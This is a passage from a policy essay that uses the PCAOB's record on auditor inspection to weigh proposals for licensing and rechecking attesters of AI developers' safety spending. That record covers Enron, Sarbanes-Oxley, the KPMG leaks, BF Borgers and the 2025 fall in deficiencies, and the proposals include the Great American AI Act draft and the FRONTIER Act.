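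Insurers may also be reluctant to cover attesters. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Those requests mostly concerned companies that use or sell AI, but a broadly worded exclusion could also affect an attester. Insurers would have no past claims to help them price cover for this kind of attestation, and a single disputed definition could lead to claims against every attester at once.

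A cap on damages makes the risk easier to insure, but it can remove most of the attester's incentive to test thoroughly. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, Germany raised the cap on what auditors owe the listed companies they audit from €4 million to €16 million, and abolished it for gross negligence. A cap of €16 million would be too low to justify the extra testing in the example, even if the attester paid for every wrong opinion.

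For safety spending, a cap on negligence claims seems sensible, at least while there are few qualified attesters. The cap should not protect an attester that lies or signs without doing the work it describes. It could be fairly low if the regulator often rechecked attestations, because a wrong opinion would be more likely to lead to a payment. In the example, raising that chance from one in five to four in five would cut the necessary payment from $167 million to about $42 million, which an insurer is much more likely to cover.

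## Oversight of auditors and the record of the PCAOB

Regularly rechecking attesters' work can make them more careful even when lawsuits against them rarely succeed. The PCAOB has rechecked the work of the auditors of American companies since 2003. Congress created it after accounting firms had reviewed one another for decades and still missed some of the largest frauds in American history.

### Enron, Andersen and peer review

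The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million. It had used partnerships to hide debts and losses. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had given Enron's accounts a clean opinion every year.

Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting to Enron's accounting. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly reviewing its own work. In February 2001 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal memo, they discussed Enron's aggressive accounting and the prospect of fees reaching $100 million a year. They decided to keep it. A month later, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an accounting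 expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Andersen therefore had people who could recognise at least some of the errors, and hiring more of them would not have helped much. In DeAngelo's terms, the firm was weak at reporting what it found.

Peer review was supposed to catch this kind of failure. Every three years, another accounting firm examined a large firm's quality controls and a selection of its audits. In about 25 years, none of the largest firms had failed a review. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time of Enron's bankruptcy, without examining the Enron audit. Reviewers had good reason to be lenient, because another large firm would soon review them. The Public Oversight Board supervised the system but depended on the profession for its budget. In 2000, the part of the AICPA that funded the board refused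 to pay for special reviews of whether firms were obeying the independence rules.

AI evaluators could easily recreate this arrangement. Charnock and colleagues suggest having outside evaluators check the embedded ones. This is useful, but if only five organisations can do the work, each reviewer knows that the firm it criticises may review it next year.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. By then a jury had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost nearly all its clients and staff.

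The Act gave the PCAOB four main jobs:

- It registers every firm that audits a US-listed company.
- It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least every three years.
- It writes auditing standards, which need the SEC's approval.
- It disciplines auditors, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation. The SEC appoints its five board members, no more than two of whom may be accountants. Listed companies fund it through a fee based on their market value. Broker-dealers have also paid since 2010, after Bernard Madoff's fraud exposed how little oversight their auditors had received.

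The Act also barred auditors from selling nine kinds of service, including internal auditing, to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor checks. But the company still pays the auditor, so the Act reduced the kind of conflict of interest seen at Enron without removing it.

Section 404 was the most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors out of its accounts, and requires the auditor of a larger company to attest to them. In the first year, about one in six of those larger companies had at least one material weakness. The SEC had expected the managers' assessment to cost an average of $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs,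 surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.4 million, including auditors' fees.

Regulators relaxed the rules in 2007, and a later SEC survey found that the average cost had fallen from $2.9 million to $2.3 million. Congress then exempted the smallest companies permanently and many newly listed ones for up to five years. In 2025 GAO reported that companies typically paid 13 percent more in audit fees in the year they lost an exemption.

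Cost would be a poor reason to exempt AI developers from a similar requirement. If a developer with a $10 billion research budget paid $4.4 million for an attestation of its controls over project codes, it would spend less than 0.05 percent of that budget. The first-year results also suggest that many companies don't know how weak their controls are until someone has to attest to them.

### Whether inspection improved audits

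To study the effect of PCAOB inspections, researchers have looked for auditors that inspection affected differently. Congress changed so much at once in 2002 that comparing audits before and after that year cannot isolate the effect of inspection.

*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) studied firms with fewer than 100 listed clients. More than 600 of them, roughly half, left the market between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left had worse records in peer reviews and inspections than those that stayed. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the next year, which DeFond and Lennox treat as a sign of stricter auditing. A new auditor might issue more warnings because it does not yet know or trust the company, but the departing firms' worse records are hard to explain that way.

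Foreign auditors provide a better comparison. Companies from many countries list shares in the United States, but for years some governments, including those of China and Switzerland, kept PCAOB inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, so permanent differences between countries are unlikely to explain the gap. Because the study compared auditors by whether they could be inspected, some of the effect may come from auditors knowing that an inspector could arrive.

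*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) asked whether investors trusted audited profits more. In simplified form, the study estimated:

change in share price = a + b × (reported profit − expected profit)

If investors doubt a company's figures, a surprisingly good profit should move its share price only a little, so b, which measures that response, will be small. Companies came under the new regime at different times, depending on when their financial year ended and when the PCAOB first inspected their auditor. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used those differences to separate the effect of inspection from that of other events, and found that b rose once oversight began. This is good evidence that investors believed inspection worked, but weaker evidence that they were right, because b measures trust in the figures rather than their accuracy.

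Together, the three studies are fairly strong evidence that inspection improved audits, but none of them counted the errors that auditors missed. A regulator of safety attestations could not repeat the studies, because attesters would not issue warnings that a company might fail, and investors may not care whether a safety share is 8 percent or 10. To learn whether its inspections worked, the regulator would have to plant misclassified projects or recheck a random sample itself.

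### What the deficiency rate measures

People usually quote audit quality as the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors choose an audit and which parts of it to review, read the auditor's working papers and interview the staff. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it, they send the firm a written comment, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides what goes into the report.

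A deficiency does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. In its description of its 2026 procedures, the PCAOB says its inspectors often cannot tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. It also warns against using an inspection report as a balanced report card on the audit firm.

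One reason is that inspectors choose some audits at random but many because they look risky, so the rate can change when the selection changes, even if the quality of the auditing stays the same. For example, if a firm does 40 percent of its 100 difficult audits badly and 5 percent of its other 900 badly, its true rate is 8.5 percent.

| Audits selected | Expected deficient audits | Reported rate |
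|---|---|---|
| 48 difficult, 16 ordinary | 20 of 64 | 31% |
| 16 difficult, 48 ordinary | About 9 of 64 | 14% |

The reported rate falls by more than half even though the firm has not improved. Both figures also overstate how often the firm does a bad audit. A separate rate for the randomly selected audits would be much easier to compare from year to year.

### KPMG and BF Borgers

A firm can also lower its deficiency rate by finding out which audits the inspectors have chosen. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2014. The next year KPMG hired a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential inspection plans, and people at the PCAOB later leaked lists of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff reviewed some of those audits again and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light in 2017 after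 a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and cheating on internal training exams.

KPMG's staff had time to rework the files because auditors could add documents for 45 days after signing. The PCAOB has since cut this to 14 days. An attester of safety spending should have to lock its file on the day it signs and send the regulator a copy, before anyone chooses which projects to recheck. A leaked list of those projects would then be much less useful.

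The other failure involved BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm that audited hundreds of listed companies. According to the SEC, its staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that had never happened. Its defective work went into more than 1,500 SEC filings between January 2021 and June 2023. PCAOB inspectors had already found deficiencies in its audits, but it kept signing audit reports until May 2024, when the SEC barred the firm and its owner and fined them $14 million.

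To suspend an auditor after a bad inspection, the PCAOB has to bring a separate disciplinary case. The law usually keeps the case secret until it ends, so companies can go on hiring the auditor in the meantime. A company that wants an undemanding auditor may even treat bad published inspection results as a reason to hire the firm. A regulator of safety attesters would need the power to suspend an attester quickly, or at least to announce that it no longer accepts that attester's reports.

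### The fall in deficiencies in 2025

The deficiency rate at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021. It reached 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) also gives results for the next two largest firms.

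| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB published the 2025 results in August 2026, while it was being cut back. A year earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to abolish it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to reduce its staff. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the PCAOB was also about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

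The firms attribute their results to better auditing. EY told Ho and Flook that its result, its best ever, followed directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deloitte pointed to its use of AI alongside human judgement.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that a fall from 20 to 8 percent would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17 percent. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but did not explain this one.

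Kramer also points to the dates of the reports. The previous year, all four were dated the same day in February. This time the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one. Kramer suspects that at least one firm persuaded the board to remove findings that the staff had proposed. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding told its clients that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

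Kramer admits that this is speculation about a secret process, and some of the evidence is against it. All six firms had also improved the year before, under the old board. Ho and Flook report that preliminary findings in 2025 already suggested another good year, before Logothetis took office in February 2026. EY accounted for about half of the 30 fewer deficient audits, but the combined deficiency rate at the other three firms also dropped, from about 17 to 9 percent.

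The 1 in 14,000 calculation rules out only bad luck in sampling. It cannot distinguish better audits from more lenient inspectors, a selection of less risky audits, or findings that the board removed. Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the PCAOB and the firms can say how much. Kramer suggests that the committees that hire auditors ask them for the draft reports, and that Congress could demand them too.

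A regulator of safety attesters could prevent this kind of dispute fairly cheaply by publishing how it selected the projects it rechecked, how many errors its staff proposed to report, and how many it still reported after considering the attester's objections. A sudden fall in reported errors would then be much easier to interpret.

### Quality control and QC 1000

Inspectors can also examine how a firm runs its audit practice, for instance whether it promotes partners for careful work or for winning clients. The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, requires firms to identify what could make their audits go wrong, design controls against it and evaluate those controls every year. It replaces standards that the profession wrote for itself before the PCAOB existed.

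The PCAOB adopted its quality control standard, QC 1000, in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September by three votes to two, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. One of the dissenters, Peirce (2024), complained that the SEC had failed to provide the external quality control that Congress had entrusted to it. The standard was due to take effect in December 2025, and firms would have filed their first evaluations by 30 November 2026 under the original timetable in the Federal Register (2025), but the PCAOB (2025) postponed it by a year. On 9 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments that would loosen the standard if the SEC approves them, and kept the effective date of 15 December 2026.

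The most disputed amendment removes a requirement for the largest firms to have an outsider assess how they evaluate their own quality control. Logothetis argued that such a reviewer could not reliably resist a firm's commercial pressures, because the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer, and could remove them. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, reports that members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group wanted to keep the role because they considered some form of independent challenge critical. George Botic, the only member remaining from the previous board, voted for the amendments but doubted that cost was a serious problem for the five largest firms.

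Logothetis identified a real weakness, but removing the reviewer leaves the firm to judge itself. He acknowledged that someone other than the firm would need to control the reviewer's appointment and pay, and thought this would be hard to arrange for private firms. It would be easier for a handful of AI attesters, because a regulator could appoint their reviewers.

Logothetis wants to base future inspections on firms' quality control, and in June he outlined plans to overhaul the whole programme (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Good controls can prevent errors across thousands of audits, while an inspector can recheck only a few hundred. But by law the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Unless Congress changes that rule, moving inspections towards quality control could leave the public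 knowing less about auditors. The move would also repeat the approach that failed with the PIP implants, whose certifier had approved the factory's quality system.

### The licensing scheme in the Great American AI Act draft

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a draft US law that would shield AI verifiers from many lawsuits, would also license them through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to audit it every six months. Those audits would not cover spending, but a law on safety shares could easily use the same system, so it is worth comparing with the PCAOB.

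| | PCAOB | Draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Firms register | The Center approves each verifier's methods and independence |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of the company's directors | The developer |
| Rechecking of audits | On a schedule set by law | When the Center's director decides |
| Published results | A report on each inspected firm | Periodic summaries of all findings together |
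| Funding | Fees on companies and broker-dealers | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees on verifiers and developers |
| Duration | Permanent | Three years unless Congress renews it |

The draft has stricter entry requirements than Sarbanes-Oxley. An applicant would have to explain its methods and how it would keep them up to date, and the director would have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant audits reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. BF Borgers could register with the PCAOB without meeting a comparable requirement. But an honest applicant may struggle to meet this standard, as METR's lack of confidence in its own methods suggests, and a less candid one might find it easier to get a licence.

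The regulator could require auditors of safety spending to pass the earlier test on already classified projects before they get a licence, instead of relying on a promise. The test would have to leave out projects on which the experts disagreed. The draft would let the director write further licensing rules, so this would probably not need a new law.

Once a verifier is licensed, the draft provides weaker oversight than the PCAOB's system. The director could order an extra audit to reproduce a verifier's findings and demand the evidence behind any report. But the draft would not require regular inspections, so a director who was short of staff or friendly to the industry could legally choose not to recheck any of the verifiers' work.

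The director would also have no clear power under the audit provisions to inspect a developer's records. PCAOB inspectors have the same limitation, but a financial auditor's file often contains copies of contracts and bank statements that an inspector can review. A technical auditor's file might contain two pages on why an experiment counts as safety research. If the auditor misunderstood the code, those pages could still look sensible. To catch the mistake, the inspector would also need the code and the results, which only the developer has.

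### The FRONTIER Act

Members of both parties introduced a successor bill on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the same broader framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in a House committee in September.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require licensed verifiers only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need a yearly audit, but the auditor would not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would still choose the auditor, so Logothetis's objection to a reviewer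 whom the firm picks and pays would also apply.

The bill defines AI development spending as everything a company pays or incurs to develop, train, modify, secure or evaluate AI. This is close to the total needed to calculate the share spent on safety, and regulators would have to check it to decide which developers the law covers. The bill does not require a figure for how much of the total went to safety.

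The later draft improves on the earlier one in several ways. A verifier would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the regulator had seen it. The developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and officials could review redactions that looked too broad. GAO would report every year on how many licensed verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry.

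The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the regulator licensed the first one with the capacity to take on a client. Waiting for a verifier is sensible, but a single licence would start that year for every very large developer. If the regulator licensed no others in that time, one organisation would have the whole market, and the regulator could hardly suspend it.

### Oversight with six developers and few attesters

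Which parts of the PCAOB's record apply to AI attestation depends on the number of firms. When 600 small auditors left the market, their clients could find better ones, whereas some AI developers might have nobody to hire if two of five attesters left. Tough inspection would still be worthwhile, but the regulator would have to help new attesters enter the market, for instance by paying for their training on developers' systems.

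Revoking a licence, the most severe penalty, would also be less credible. The earlier draft would require the director to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. In the earlier example of five organisations, three of them with conflicts of interest, losing one licence could leave a developer with only one possible attester. The director would then be tempted to decide that the models had been acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would spare a verifier that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is fairer and gives verifiers a reason to report bad news. Still, a regulator of safety attesters would need milder penalties that it could use in practice, such as fines, a ban on the individual who signed, or a second attester at the first one's expense.

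Deficiency rates would mean very little. The PCAOB inspected 256 Big Four audits in 2025, while six developers would produce six attestations a year. If attesters wrongly approved one report in five, the regulator would find no wrong reports at all in about one year in four, even if it rechecked every report perfectly:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Rechecking individual decisions about projects would be more informative. With a random sample of 100 decisions from each attester, a regulator could usually tell an error rate of 20 percent from one of 8 percent. At one expert day per decision, rechecking five attesters would take 500 days a year, which a small staff of two or three full-time experts could handle. The experts would still have to agree on which decisions were wrong.

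Having so few developers also makes it hard to publish findings without identifying the developer concerned. The PCAOB calls companies "Issuer A" and "Issuer B" in its reports, and leaves out the industry if it would identify the company. Anyone who follows AI could probably work out which of six developers had moved a $240 million training run into its safety budget. The regulator would do better to name the developer and let it withhold technical details than to publish only combined summaries of all findings, which would not help users decide which attester to trust.

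Staff would move between the regulator, the attesters and the developers, as they did between the PCAOB and KPMG, but within a much smaller group. Someone who had spent a year rechecking safety projects would know which kinds of mislabelling the regulator tended to miss. The regulator could impose a waiting period before such a person joined a developer, and it could also change its tests every year to make that knowledge less useful.

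Political pressure may be the hardest problem. The PCAOB has its own funding and a board outside the government, but the SEC can still replace board members and approves the budget every year, most recently in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The AI draft would offer less protection, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. The first audits would be due within a year of the law taking effect, so verifiers would have about two years of audits to learn from before the scheme expired.

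The parts of the PCAOB's work that Congress wrote into law have lasted best. Under a new board and a smaller budget, the PCAOB still had to inspect the largest firms every year and publish a report on each one, which is how outsiders noticed the sudden fall in deficiencies. A spending law could likewise specify how many projects the regulator must recheck at each developer, require it to choose some at random, and set a date for publishing the results. A hostile administration could still appoint lenient inspectors, but it would have a harder time hiding their leniency.
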